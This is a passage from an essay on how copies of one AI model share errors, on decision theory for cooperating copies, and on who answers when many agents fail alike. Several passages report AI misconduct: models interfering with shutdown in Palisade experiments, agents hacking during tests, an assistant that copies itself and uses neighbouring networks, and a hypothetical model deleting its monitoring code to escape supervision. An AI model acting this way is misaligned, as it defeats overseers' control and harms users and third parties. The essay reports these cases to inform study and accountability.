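Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models, most of them now rather old, from seven families. Each model judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, for 1,000 pairs of sentences. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality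 would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer. People's errors are correlated too, though less so. For human annotators, Kohli's effective number of independent judges ranges from 4.0 to 5.8 on three sets of questions.

Copies of one model can be much more alike than that. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, gave fifteen models 529 questions that people can only answer by rough estimation, such as how much coffee the participants at a conference drank. They collected about 2.5 million answers before any agent had seen another's. The errors of two copies of one model had a typical correlation of 0.906. Thirty copies are therefore equivalent to 1.10 independent agents, and averaging their estimates reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. For agents on different models, the correlation was 0.591, which makes thirty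 of them equivalent to 1.65 independent agents. All the models were small or medium-sized and worked without extended reasoning, so the figures for leading models may differ.

Fortuna and Bertalanič split the error of each answer into three parts:

error = μ + cⱼ + u

Here μ is the model's general tendency to guess too high or too low, *c*ⱼ is the further error that all copies make on question *j*, and *u* is what the random draw adds to one particular answer. The values of *u* for different copies were practically uncorrelated, so averaging thirty answers to a question largely cancels *u* but leaves μ and *c*ⱼ. This shared error might come from the training text or from something about the question. Mistakes in the answer key could also cause it, but Fortuna and Bertalanič checked the key and found that they were not the main source.

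The formula for nₑ is exact only if all agents are equally reliable and all pairs are equally correlated, and it works better for averages than for majority votes. An average value of *r* can hide a few agents that always fail together in an otherwise varied group. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) treats the failure of a vulnerable subgroup separately from the failure of a whole panel.

The value of *r* also depends on which questions are used to calculate it. If a thousand agents make a single choice between two equally good suppliers, each with the small lean that Buecheler and colleagues measured, their random draws are independent. So *r* is 0 and the agents count as a thousand independent judges, even though they share the same lean. The effective number describes how much the agents' errors vary together, so it doesn't reveal an error that all of them make every time.

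### How people learn that they can be wrong

People often discover a mistake because somebody disagrees with them. Pettit argues that disagreement is also part of how we come to understand what a mistake is. He offers this account in answer to a puzzle about rules that Saul Kripke drew from Ludwig Wittgenstein.

A child learns what a chanterelle is from a few dozen mushrooms, but any set of examples fits countless rules, and these rules disagree about the next mushroom. Her disposition to follow one of them can't alone make her answers right or wrong. If her rule were whichever one she is disposed to follow, any mushroom she is disposed to call a chanterelle would be one by that rule, and she could never be wrong.

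In *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following*, Pettit (2023) looks for the missing standard in ordinary human practices. Examples make a child sensitive to a class of things, much as conditioning does an animal. When she gathers mushrooms with her grandmother, they both attend to the same class, and she becomes aware of it as something they have in common. Her grandmother is also teaching her, so the two expect to agree. If the child picks a mushroom and her grandmother throws it out, they can recognise that at least one of them isn't operating properly, perhaps because the light is bad or the grandmother needs new glasses.

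Pettit writes about people, so applying his account to copies is an inference. Two copies with identical dispositions and information will sort every mushroom the same way, including the ones they get wrong. They will never have the disagreement that prompts the child and her grandmother to look for a mistake. Copies can correct each other only where something makes them differ, such as their records or their random draws. If one purchasing agent's record shows late deliveries from the first supplier, that agent can warn another whose record doesn't.

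In earlier work, Pettit granted that a person on her own can notice when today's answer differs from yesterday's. An agent can do something similar by answering the same question twice, which will catch an occasional slip but not an error it makes every time.

This inference concerns how much copies can do for one another once training is over. It doesn't imply that language models lack the idea of being wrong. They learned from human writing, in which people constantly correct one another, and later training made answers that scored badly less likely.

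### When copies debate

Researchers sometimes have agents debate in the hope that they will correct each other. Each agent answers a question, reads the others' answers and revises its own. Fortuna and Bertalanič ran two rounds of revision with teams of copies, and the copies soon came to agree. In teams of five, the typical spread of answers fell by 93%, but the error that copies shared on each question changed by less than 1%. Averaging and debate together reduced a single agent's error by 2.1% and took fifteen times as much computation as generating one answer.

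To test where even this small gain came from, other agents revised twice while seeing only their own previous answers. They improved at least as much as the debaters, although their answers moved further apart. So the gain came from revising, and contact with other copies only made the debaters agree.

We would expect this given the inference from Pettit. The copies disagreed at first because their random draws differed, but resolving the disagreement moved them toward their common answer without bringing them closer to the truth. Lorenz and colleagues (2011) found that people, too, came to agree without becoming more accurate when they saw one another's estimates.

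Copies are better at correcting occasional slips. If a model usually reaches the right answer but sometimes makes a mistake, taking the most common of several answers helps, as Wang and colleagues (2023) found on reasoning tasks. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that pooling thirty copies' guesses about the number of objects in a container reduced one model's error by 21.7%. Chance accounted for a larger share of the error on these questions than on any of their other sets. The copies don't need to talk to each other for this kind of correction. Choi and colleagues (2025) attribute most of the benefit of debate to the vote over the agents' answers and little to the exchange.

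Agents on different models disagree for reasons besides chance, so we should expect them to correct each other more than copies do. Averaging the estimates of five similarly accurate models gave 6.6% less error than when each model worked in a team of its own copies. But the mixed team was no better than a team of copies of its best member. The debate software misread some of the agents' numbers, and in about a third of the mixed teams an agent saw a wrong version of another's answer. Fortuna and Bertalanič therefore draw no conclusion about whether debate between different models adds anything, and the expectation that they correct each other more remains untested.

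A simpler way to vary the copies' answers is to increase the randomness of the draws, but with four of the models this changed the team's error by about 1% at most. The answers spread more than four times as far apart but still scattered around the same wrong answers.

The firm that has one agent check another's order runs a similar risk. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, shared mistakes counted as correct. The grader therefore overrated models less accurate than itself, especially ones from its own company. Checking against known answers is more informative but still limited. When Fortuna and Bertalanič used questions with known answers to adjust the models' estimates, they removed the general bias μ but not the error specific to each question.

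### A prisoner's dilemma between copies

Similarity may help agents when they need to cooperate. Suppose two purchasing agents running on the same model work for different firms, and a supplier has a small stock of cheap toner. Each agent can hold back and order what its firm needs this month, or hoard and try to buy a year's supply. They can't communicate, and they will never deal with each other again. The table shows what each outcome is worth to the first agent's firm.

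| | The copy holds back | The copy hoards |
|---|---|---|
| The agent holds back | 3 | 0 |
| The agent hoards | 5 | 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent gets more by hoarding, no matter what the other does, but both get more if both hold back than if both hoard.

Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news, meaning the one whose likely outcome is best given that the agent has chosen it. Let *q* be the chance that the copy makes the same choice as the agent, whichever choice that is. Then

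holding back is worth 3q + 0(1 − q) = 3q

hoarding is worth 1q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q

Holding back is better when 3*q* is greater than 5 − 4*q*, that is, when *q* exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. At 90%, holding back is worth 2.7 and hoarding 1.4.

Causal decision theory considers only what the act would bring about. The agent's order has no effect on the copy's order, so the copy holds back with some fixed chance *p* whatever the agent does. Then

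holding back is worth 3p

hoarding is worth 5p + 1(1 − p) = 4p + 1

Hoarding is better by p + 1, however likely the copy is to hold back. A causal theorist can admit that the copies will probably match, because training shaped both of them. But holding back to make the copy cooperate would be like keeping an umbrella closed to prevent rain, since a closed umbrella is good evidence of dry weather but doesn't cause it.

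An evidential theorist can point out that two copies following her advice get 3 each, while two following causal theory get 1 each. The causal theorist will answer that each hoarder still did better than it would have by holding back, given what the other did. Philosophers haven't settled this dispute for people, and copies make it more pressing, since few people ever face somebody whose choices match theirs 90% of the time.

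Douglas Hofstadter tried the game on people and described the result in *Scientific American* in 1983. He wrote to twenty friends, offering them these payoffs in dollars and asking each for a single choice to be played against everyone else's. He hoped they would see that equally rational players must choose alike, and would therefore cooperate. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while the six cooperators earned $15 each. If all twenty had cooperated, each would have earned $57.

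Even for copies, a high value of *q* isn't guaranteed. Suppose an agent knows that its model has a strong tendency in this game but doesn't know which one. Either copies hold back 95% of the time or they hoard 95% of the time, and both seem equally likely. If the agent chooses to hold back, its model is probably of the cooperative kind, and the chance that the copy also holds back is

0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905

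This is well above 5/7. Now suppose the developer has published how often copies hold back, and the figure is 95%. The agent can no longer learn anything about the copy from its own choice, because the two random draws are independent. Holding back is worth 3 × 0.95 = 2.85 and hoarding is worth 5 × 0.95 + 0.05 = 4.80, so evidential reasoning now favours hoarding too. In this example, the agent had an evidential reason to cooperate only because it didn't know its own disposition.

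### Choosing a policy

An agent can avoid this result by asking a different question. Instead of asking which order to place, it can ask how often agents like it should hold back. If both copies hold back with probability *s*, each gets on average

3s² + 5s(1 − s) + (1 − s)² = 1 + 3s − s²

which rises steadily from 1, when they always hoard, to 3, when they always hold back. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend a general version of this idea in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). They recommend choosing as if one were settling the output of one's decision procedure wherever that procedure runs, including in a copy. A causal theorist will object that an agent at work can't set *s*, because training has already fixed it. The developer can set *s*, and for the developer even causal reasoning recommends a model that cooperates with its copies, provided the developer cares about both firms.

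A developer can also encourage agents to think for themselves about policies. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the values the company wants Claude to have, and it plays a large part in Claude's training. It lists correlation among the ways Claude differs from a human professional. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so the copies' choices are highly correlated and consistent mistakes compound. Claude usually can't verify who is writing to it, so Anthropic suggests that it imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and ask which policy for responding would be best overall. Claude should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a thousand, or in a million, would use the answer to hurt people. It can grant others even if most senders have bad intentions, because the answers could do little harm.

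In simple cases, judging the policy gives the same answer as judging a single reply. If one sender in a thousand would do harm, the expected harm of one reply is a thousandth of that harm, and a thousand replies have a thousand times the expected harm of one. The expected benefits grow in the same proportion, so a thousand replies are worth giving whenever one is.

The verdicts can differ when the combined effect of many choices isn't the sum of their separate effects. Suppose one supplier is £10 cheaper per order but can fill only 200 orders on time, and each late order costs a firm £20. Each of a thousand purchasing agents, considering only its own order, expects to save £10. If all of them choose this supplier, the lower price saves £10,000, but the 800 late orders cost £16,000, for a net loss of £6,000. A better policy is for each agent to choose the cheap supplier with a probability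 of about 20%. Their random draws then lead identical agents to make different choices, and the supplier receives about 200 orders.

Anthropic also says that if another instance of Claude is negotiating for someone else, Claude should be courteous to it and considerate towards the other party, but shouldn't represent that party's interests. This could affect the toner game, because an agent that cares about the other firm has different payoffs. If it valued a point for the other firm more than two-thirds as much as a point for its own, holding back would be better whatever the copy did, and the two decision theories would agree.

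An instance that directs others as its assistants should treat what they send back as information to evaluate, not as instructions. Given the measured correlations, ten matching reports from such assistants may be little stronger evidence than one. Anthropic also wants correction to come from outside, saying that a version of Claude could turn out to have mistaken views or harmful values and that people need to be able to find and correct these before they proliferate.

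### Does deciding for all copies mean more agency or less?

Suppose a purchasing agent chooses its order by asking what all its copies should do. One could argue that this gives it more individual agency than an agent that considers only its own order, because it can respond to more reasons. The agent that considers only its own order ignores the fact that 800 orders will be late, or that a thousand agents with the same lean would put the other suppliers out of business. The agent that considers all the copies can treat these effects as reasons to choose differently. If it still decides that every copy should buy from the first supplier, it intends the shared regularity that an observer would find in the sales figures. Kant similarly asked people to test their principles by considering whether everyone could act on them, and he thought that people who live by such principles are autonomous.

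One could also argue that the agent has less individual agency, because the other 999 agents would have reached the same policy without it. Its own deliberation makes no difference to the pattern by the test List and Spiekermann apply to social explanations. The policy may also require it to accept a worse deal for its firm, such as when it randomly draws a supplier that charges £10 more. And since its weights largely determine which policies it finds convincing, it may seem to discover the decision rather than make it. But a similar objection applies to people if their characters determine what they find convincing, so this last point isn't specific to copies.

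A policy can also take account of the details of a case. It can tell an agent whose office printer takes only one make of toner to buy that make, whatever the other agents do. The loss of discretion is therefore smaller than it first appears. The more serious worry is that each copy's deliberation is redundant, but whether it is depends on how we count agents. If the model is the agent, nothing is redundant, because there is one decision with a thousand effects. If each thread is an agent, each has reasoned its way to a policy that the others would have followed anyway. The threads would still not be a group agent, because they have no joint procedure for deciding.

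An agent that decides for all its copies can also misidentify them. The other firm's agent may have the same weights but a prompt that tells it to get the best deal no matter what. If the first agent holds back because it expects a copy to do the same, it gets 0 and the other agent gets 5.

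## Who answers when many agents fail in the same way?

The forty firms have now overpaid for toner for weeks, and suppliers further down the directory have lost orders they should have won on price. Both groups will want somebody to answer for it. The purchasing agents own nothing, so they can't compensate anyone. That leaves the developer that trained the model, the consultant who sold the template, the firms that run the agents and the owners of the shared board. What each owes depends on which version of the story is true and on what kind of answer the victims want.

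### Blame, explanation, repair and liability

Suppose a landlady hires a qualified plumber to fit a boiler, and the boiler floods the flat below. She chose carefully, so nobody should blame her. But she should still find out what happened, tell her neighbour and have the leak fixed. Depending on the law, she may also have to pay to repair his ceiling.

Moral blame requires that someone acted badly or carelessly and could have known better. A duty to explain falls mainly on whoever has the information, and a duty to repair falls mainly on whoever had a part in the harm and can undo it. Legal liability is an obligation that a court will enforce. It may depend on fault, a contract, or just having sold the product that caused the damage.

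Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, mention a review of 217 articles on charities and similar organisations that found 113 different conceptions of accountability. They still find a common pattern, in which one party has to account for its conduct to another that is entitled to ask. The first party gives information, the two debate whether the conduct was justified, and the questioner then reaches a judgement and may impose a sanction. The outcome may also be a correction of the error, compensation or a guarantee that it won't happen again. For the forty firms, a guarantee might be a test for position bias before every release, which the developer could offer without admitting fault.

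The duty to explain a failure often arises before anyone has proved liability. Senator Josh Hawley didn't have to show that OpenAI was liable for the attack on Hugging Face before questioning the company about it. He sent 16 questions and asked for answers by 1 October 2026, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

### Who had control in each version

The table shows who could have prevented or stopped the failure, and what evidence would help decide whether they deserve blame.

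| Version | Who had most control | Who can explain it | Who can repair it | Evidence about blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Quirk of training | The developer | The developer | The developer by retraining, or a firm by sorting the list | Whether the developer tested the model on long lists |
| (b) Template | The consultant, then each firm | The consultant | Anyone who can delete the line | What the consultant promised, and whether the firms read the template |
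| (c) Update | The developer | The developer | The developer, by restoring the old weights | Release notes, and whether firms could have kept the old version |
| (d) Copying | The owners of the board | The owners, with the firms' help | The owners, or a firm by disconnecting its agents | What the owners could see of the trend |

In (a), blame depends on whether the developer could have expected the bias. Researchers had published experiments on position bias in shopping agents by 2025, so a developer that later sold a purchasing model without testing for it was probably careless. The firms were a little careless too, because a clerk who compared ten orders with the directory would have noticed the problem.

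The consultant's instruction in (b) would suit a firm that cares more about speed than price. If he said so when he sold the template, the firms simply made a poor choice. If he advertised it as a way to save money, he deserves more of the blame. The firms could also have read the template, whereas they would have learned nothing from reading a model's weights.

Timing matters most in (c). On Tuesday morning, no firm had reason to suspect its agents. A firm that is still overpaying a month later has less of an excuse. And if the developer let customers stay on the old version, a firm that chose automatic updates gave up control it could have kept.

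Blame is hardest to assign in (d). The first agents to post had done well with the supplier, and the later ones had a sensible reason to trust a popular recommendation. Each firm saw only its own twenty-five agents. Only the board's owners could see the whole trend, and they could have displayed current prices beside every recommendation. If they never thought to look, their fault was small compared with the damage, but nobody else could have stopped it early.

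To decide legal liability, courts would start with the contracts, which often limit what a developer or a consultant owes. The suppliers have no contract with either, and their loss is purely financial. Many legal systems compensate such losses only in narrow circumstances, so the suppliers may not be compensated, even if they get an explanation and the market is repaired.

*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) proposes a simpler way to trace responsibility. It starts from the principle that no agent can promise anything on another's behalf. Whoever receives an output can accept or refuse it, so responsibility tends to lie with the receiver. The software that runs an AI agent is responsible for acting on the model's reply, and the agent's owner is ultimately responsible for the agent.

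On this principle, most of the responsibility falls on the forty firms in every version. That would help a supplier who needs to know whom to contact. But a firm can make little use of its power to refuse if it doesn't know anything has changed, as on the Monday night of (c). Burgess partly allows for this by holding the provider responsible for serious bugs and accepting that negligence can shift the blame. The principle is also a poor guide to fixing the fault, because forty firms can each refuse bad orders for years without anybody correcting the weights.

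### Does an agent's own disposition let people off?

Some people object to saying that AI agents have dispositions of their own, because a developer might then blame the agents instead of itself. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes one such critic, Mitchell, on agents that broke into computer systems during tests. Their developers had built them to find weaknesses in software and put them in flawed or permissive environments. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," Mitchell says, and calling this "going rogue" may hide the human decisions that made it possible.

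The danger is real, but the excuse is a bad one because blaming one party doesn't make others less responsible. A bank robber and the driver who waits outside can both be fully responsible for the robbery. Arbel and colleagues imagine a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. Even if his motives are entirely his own, the company is liable if a manager told him to do it, if its policies encouraged him, or if it could easily have prevented it.

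An agent's settled disposition can even increase the responsibility of the people around it. If a dog has bitten three visitors, the inclination to bite belongs to the dog, and that is why we blame the owner who lets it off the lead. Under an old rule of English common law, an owner who knew of such an inclination was liable for the next bite even without proof of carelessness. An owner has a better excuse if the dog bit only because a stranger kicked it. Similarly, a developer can discover a stable disposition by testing for it, and a firm that knows about the disposition chooses to accept it. They would have a better excuse if a hacker had secretly rewritten the template overnight.

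Thought experiments about manipulation support the same conclusion. If Pereboom's Professor Plum isn't to blame for a murder because neuroscientists programmed him, the neuroscientists are still to blame.

Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, goes further and argues that AI systems can't be morally responsible at all. Dai uses three conditions from List and Pettit. The agent must face a choice between right and wrong, be able to judge the options, and have the control needed to choose between them. A language model might meet the first two. But for many kinds of harm Dai doubts that it has the relevant control, because being able to represent a moral judgement doesn't guarantee being able to act on it. A purchasing agent that recognises the better offer but keeps obeying the template may be an example. (A defender of the agent could answer that a clerk under strict orders has no more control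 than this, and that we still hold clerks responsible for some of what they do.)

Dai recommends treating an AI system as the outcome of a political process, meaning one in which people's aims conflict and each deserves respect. We can then ask whether the process was legitimate. That question is relevant to the suppliers because nobody consulted them about the reward, the template or the board.

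Sometimes nobody may be to blame. A careful developer could test thoroughly and still miss a shared disposition that no one could have foreseen. This is true whether or not we call the disposition the agents' own. The developer would still have a duty to explain and repair the fault, and the law could still decide who pays for the harm.

### Which AI did it?

It is hard to hold anyone responsible without knowing which agent did the harm. In the story that opens the article by Arbel and colleagues, an assistant copies itself seventeen times to speed up a home internet connection, and appears to succeed. Three months later, two FBI agents come to the door because the connection has been using neighbouring networks, including a defence contractor's.

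The owner asks the assistant to investigate. The assistant had consulted another company's model and a group of small, cheap agents. Those agents had consulted a mapping service called MeshBoost. Something that identified itself as "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" had authorised one of the routes, but nobody will admit to running it. The small agents stopped running months ago. MeshBoost claims that its agents only relay what users provide.

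Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of AI identity that the law would need. *Thin* identity connects each action by an AI to a human or company that can answer for it, much as banks have to know which customer is behind a payment. *Thick* identity sorts the AIs themselves into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty for bad conduct reaches the AI that chose to act that way.

They think thin identity is not enough. The responsible human may be abroad or have no money. Even a careful owner can't foresee or watch everything an agent does, because the point of using an agent is to avoid making every decision oneself. In such cases the law may have to influence the agent directly, by ensuring that harmful conduct sets back its goals.

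They explain the need for thick identity with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either misbehaves, a court blames Anna. Punishing Anna won't deter Betty if Betty doesn't care about her. If the twins care only that one of them gets what she wants, they don't mind which one the court punishes, and Anna will happily confess to everything. The court has to treat them as two agents in the first case and as one in the second, although the twins look the same in both.

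On this test, the purchasing agents are closer to the first pair of twins. They share a habit, but each is trying to buy well for its own firm, and a fine on one firm's agent costs the others nothing. Perhaps some models care about their copies, which would complicate the matter. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which models interfered with attempts to shut them down, and did so more often when the prompt said the computer held the only copy of the model. This may reflect concern for copies, but the prompt also said the model would never run again, which may have made the shutdown seem more serious.

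### Forty algorithmic corporations

To solve both problems, Arbel and colleagues propose the *algorithmic corporation*, or A-corp, a new kind of legal entity that people own and AIs run. Like an ordinary company, it can hold property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name. Its owners must disclose their identities.

An A-corp acts through a secret digital key. The AI that holds the key can give other AIs limited permissions, called tokens. One token might let a copy inspect network settings but not change them, and another might let a copy spend up to $100. Banks and sellers check the token before they accept an instruction. Every action therefore leaves a signed record linking the token to the key and the key to the owners. The A-corp can't excuse itself by claiming that a rogue copy exceeded its authority, because whatever the copies do with its credentials counts as its own act.

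This provides thin identity. Thick identity is supposed to emerge by itself, without anyone having to settle whether eighteen copies are one mind. AIs need money and computing power to achieve anything, and the A-corp owns both. The keyholder will therefore share broad permissions only with AIs whose goals it trusts. An A-corp that shares them carelessly will waste its resources and fail, so the A-corps that survive should behave like agents with coherent goals.

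Suppose each of the forty firms puts its purchasing agents into an A-corp. Any supplier can then trace any order to the right firm, and on the board in (d) a signature could show which firm's agent had posted which recommendation. But tracing orders to their owners doesn't reveal why the agents are alike, and the developer whose reward or update caused the lean in (a) or (c) owns none of the A-corps. Arbel and colleagues do say that somebody who negligently creates a harmful AI remains liable under ordinary law. In those two versions, the developer's liability would have to rest mostly on that law.

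Penalties might not work well either. Arbel and colleagues observe that an employee is better placed than his employer to prevent his own crimes, because he knows his plans and can watch himself without effort. A purchasing agent, however, may not detect that it favours the first supplier. And even if a fine taught one A-corp to sort the list by price, only its own records would contain the lesson, and the other thirty-nine would go on as before until they were fined too or learned of the case.

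Competition has a similar limit, because it can remove bad habits only if competitors' habits differ. If all forty A-corps overpay by the same amount, none is at a disadvantage. A rival that used a different model would have an advantage, so the argument from competition is stronger when firms use many models than when they all use the same one.

Shared failures also make it harder to pay the victims. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, which means that the owners can normally lose no more than they put in, though courts could make exceptions for underfunded A-corps and for fraud. Suppose an insurer covers all forty A-corps, and each has a 5% chance per year of causing a £10,000 loss. The expected cost is

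40 × 0.05 × £10,000 = £20,000

a year. If the A-corps fail independently, the insurer will very rarely face more than six claims in one year, or £60,000. If they all fail together, it will pay nothing in most years and £400,000 in about one year out of twenty. An insurer that held £60,000 in reserve would be safe in the first case and bankrupt in the second.

### Duties for humans only

The legal scholar Jack Balkin holds that the key question for law is how to divide rights and duties among human beings when AI systems cause injuries, and that the systems themselves have no duties. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay reach a similar result but are more willing to speak of an AI's intentions. They regard legal intent as a tool for deciding who is bound and who pays, and courts have never needed direct access to anyone's mind to use it.

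In the American case *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later insisted that he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably suggested that he meant it. Statutes on electronic contracts similarly allow software to make a binding contract that no human has looked at. The intention to contract comes from the decision to use the software. Each purchasing agent's order therefore binds its firm, whatever the agent did or didn't intend.

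Gervais and Nay want courts to treat an AI's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes and attribute it to an identifiable human or company, much as courts already attribute employees' conduct to employers. They argue that this would serve the practical purposes of legal personhood without giving AI systems any moral standing.

For the supplier case, their approach seems better than the A-corp. In each version, some person or company has more power over the shared disposition than any of the agents, so making that person or company responsible can correct a thousand agents at once. Arbel and colleagues have a stronger case when an agent harms someone by carrying out its own plan and no human could reasonably have prevented it. The two approaches could also work together, since courts need reliable records of which agent acted for whom even if only humans can be liable.

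### A defect in every copy

Product law offers another way to deal with many identical failures. When a batch of kettles has faulty wiring, the maker is responsible for the design they share, and it may have to recall even kettles that have never given anyone a shock.

The Court of Justice of the European Union applied similar reasoning to pacemakers in 2015, after Boston Scientific found that some of its devices might fail early. The court held that a device could count as defective because it belonged to a group with a potential defect, without proof that the device itself was faulty. Patients shouldn't have to wait for their pacemakers to fail to find out whether they are defective. Copies of a model are more alike than any batch of pacemakers, so the reasoning should apply to them at least as well if the harm is serious enough.

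Gervais and Nay explain that US courts traditionally classed software as information or a service rather than a product, so a victim had to prove that somebody had been negligent. Courts have recently begun to analyse AI systems in terms of design and foreseeable use, for example in a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character Technologies.

The European Union's Product Liability Directive of 2024 (2024/2853) explicitly counts software as a product, including software that runs in the cloud. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not carelessness. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Member states must write the rules into national law by that date, and the German justice ministry published a draft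 in September 2025.

The rules on updates matter most for version (c). A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product on the market. Under the new directive, it can't use this defence if the defect comes from software or an update within its control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. "Control" includes being able to supply updates, directly or through somebody else. A developer that replaces the weights on Monday night therefore can't defend itself by showing that its model was harmless when first sold.

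The other versions are less clear. In (a), the developer might argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, a defence that member states may restrict. In (b), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it also counts as a manufacturer, but it is debatable whether one line in a template is a substantial modification. The board in (d) would count as part of the product only if the agents needed it to perform one of their functions, and they can buy toner without it.

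The directive would not help the forty firms, because it compensates natural persons, not companies, and covers injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not overpayment. It would apply if the agents instead controlled home heating and an update made them turn it off on frosty nights, causing pipes to burst. Each household could then claim from the developer without having to show that its own agent had behaved worse than the neighbours'.

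A recent recall shows how this works for a fleet. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In the autumn of 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's cars had illegally passed its stopped school buses 19 times since the start of the school year. Five of these came after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem. In December, Waymo issued a software recall covering more than 3,000 vehicles.

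When a human driver illegally passes a stopped school bus, the police fine only that driver. Waymo's recall covered the whole fleet, including cars that had never encountered a school bus, because they all had the same disposition. The five later cases show that an update can reach every car quickly without fixing the problem. A recall works only if the cause is in the product, so it would do little good in (d).

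### Finding the agent that failed

Engineers often want to know which agent in a team caused a failure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected records of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems and had people mark the agent and the step responsible. They defined the cause as the earliest error whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The best automated method named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2%.

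In *Abduct, Act, Predict*, West and colleagues (2025) did better on the same records by having a model work out what would have happened if a suspect step had gone differently. Their method found the step that caused the failure in 47.5% of cases in automatically generated systems and 29.3% in systems designed by people. Newer models may have improved on this, but even a method that always found the right step would not fully explain a failure when the agents are alike.

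Suppose one of the firms has one agent choose a supplier and another approve the choice. The first agent picks the expensive toner. Correcting its choice would have saved the order, so it is responsible by the test of Zhang and colleagues. But the order would have been just as bad with any of the other 999 agents in its place. The test correctly shows where in the process the mistake occurred, but not that the agent who made it differs from the others. A manager who assumes it does will replace it with an identical agent, which would make the same mistake.

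Investigators can avoid this by running a second test, in which they replace the agent instead of correcting its action. If a fresh copy without the old agent's records does no better, but an agent on a different model does, the cause is probably in the weights. By List and Spiekermann's standard, the particular agent makes no difference to the result but the model does, so the model is what needs attention.

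The same test matters for blame. If all her colleagues would have made the same mistake, an employee can fairly ask why her employer trained them that way. This may not excuse her completely, since a widespread habit can still be a bad one. But it shifts attention to the employer, just as the purchasing agents' similarity shifts attention to the developer.

### Investigating what the agents share

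The right fix also depends on the cause. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a model that deletes the code an AI company uses to monitor it. The deletion alone doesn't show whether the model was confused or meant to escape supervision. If it was confused, for example while trying to make a program run faster, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. But if it meant to escape supervision, it would find a way around the filter, and the company would need stronger protection.

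METR published proposals for such investigations on 28 July 2026. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of incidents and to have independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst ones. METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

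METR wants an investigation to establish what happened, including which models were involved, how their reasoning developed, and whether different instances colluded. Investigators would then look for the cause, asking whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, whether it had appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedy would address its source.

Investigators would need to run the models themselves in similar situations, read full transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. In the most thorough investigations, the developer would also retrain the model without parts of its training data to see what changes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggests narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner.

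These proposals suit shared dispositions because most of them concern the model and its training rather than one agent's conduct. They also depend on the developer's cooperation. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model involved, so the outside investigators couldn't test it. According to METR and Redwood Research, the research organisations that carried out the investigation, OpenAI also set the period it covered. A developer may have good security reasons for such limits, but the limits leave the developer in control of evidence about its own responsibility.

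Agents might also help to explain their own behaviour. Cranefield and Oren want to design agents that can give accounts of what they did, demand accounts from others, and change their behaviour as a result. Suppose a firm's auditing program asks a purchasing agent why it chose the first supplier, and the agent answers that it bought on price. The auditor points out that the fifth supplier was cheaper and gives the agent a new procedure that compares every price before ordering. This could correct the problem without anyone finding the cause.

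An audit would work less well if the auditor ran on the same model as the agents and shared their lean. Correcting one agent also leaves the others unchanged. Cranefield and Oren cite the political scientist Mark Bovens, who observes that when officials account for themselves in public, others in similar positions learn what people expect of them. With purchasing agents, somebody would have to put the lesson into every agent's record or into the model's weights.

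### Records that would tell the versions apart

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) sorts the causes of an incident into system-related factors (such as training data), contextual factors (such as malicious instructions hidden in an email) and cognitive factors (such as misunderstanding a request). It recommends that developers and operators keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools the agent used, and give investigators access to these on request so they can identify the factors involved.

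For the purchasing agents, we can be more specific.

| Record | Who would keep it | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| The model version behind each order, and the date of every update | Developer and firms | Whether the lean began with an update, as in (c) |
| The old weights, and results of tests on short and long lists | Developer | Whether the lean was there before the directory grew, as in (a) |
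| The dated text of each firm's system prompt | Firms and consultant | Whether the lean began with the template, as in (b) |
| Which posts each agent read before each order | Owners of the board and firms | Whether agents changed their choice after reading recommendations, as in (d) |
| The suppliers, prices and order of the list that each agent saw | Owners of the directory | Whether the agents were really passing over better offers |

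Small differences between the firms would be especially helpful to investigators looking for the cause. Suppose six firms had postponed Monday's update until Friday. If their agents were still choosing by price on Wednesday while the others favoured the first supplier, the update would be the likely cause. Firms that had edited the template or never joined the board would allow similar comparisons. But if all forty firms did everything in the same way and at the same time, investigators would have to create a comparison by running the old weights again, or by removing the template or the board.

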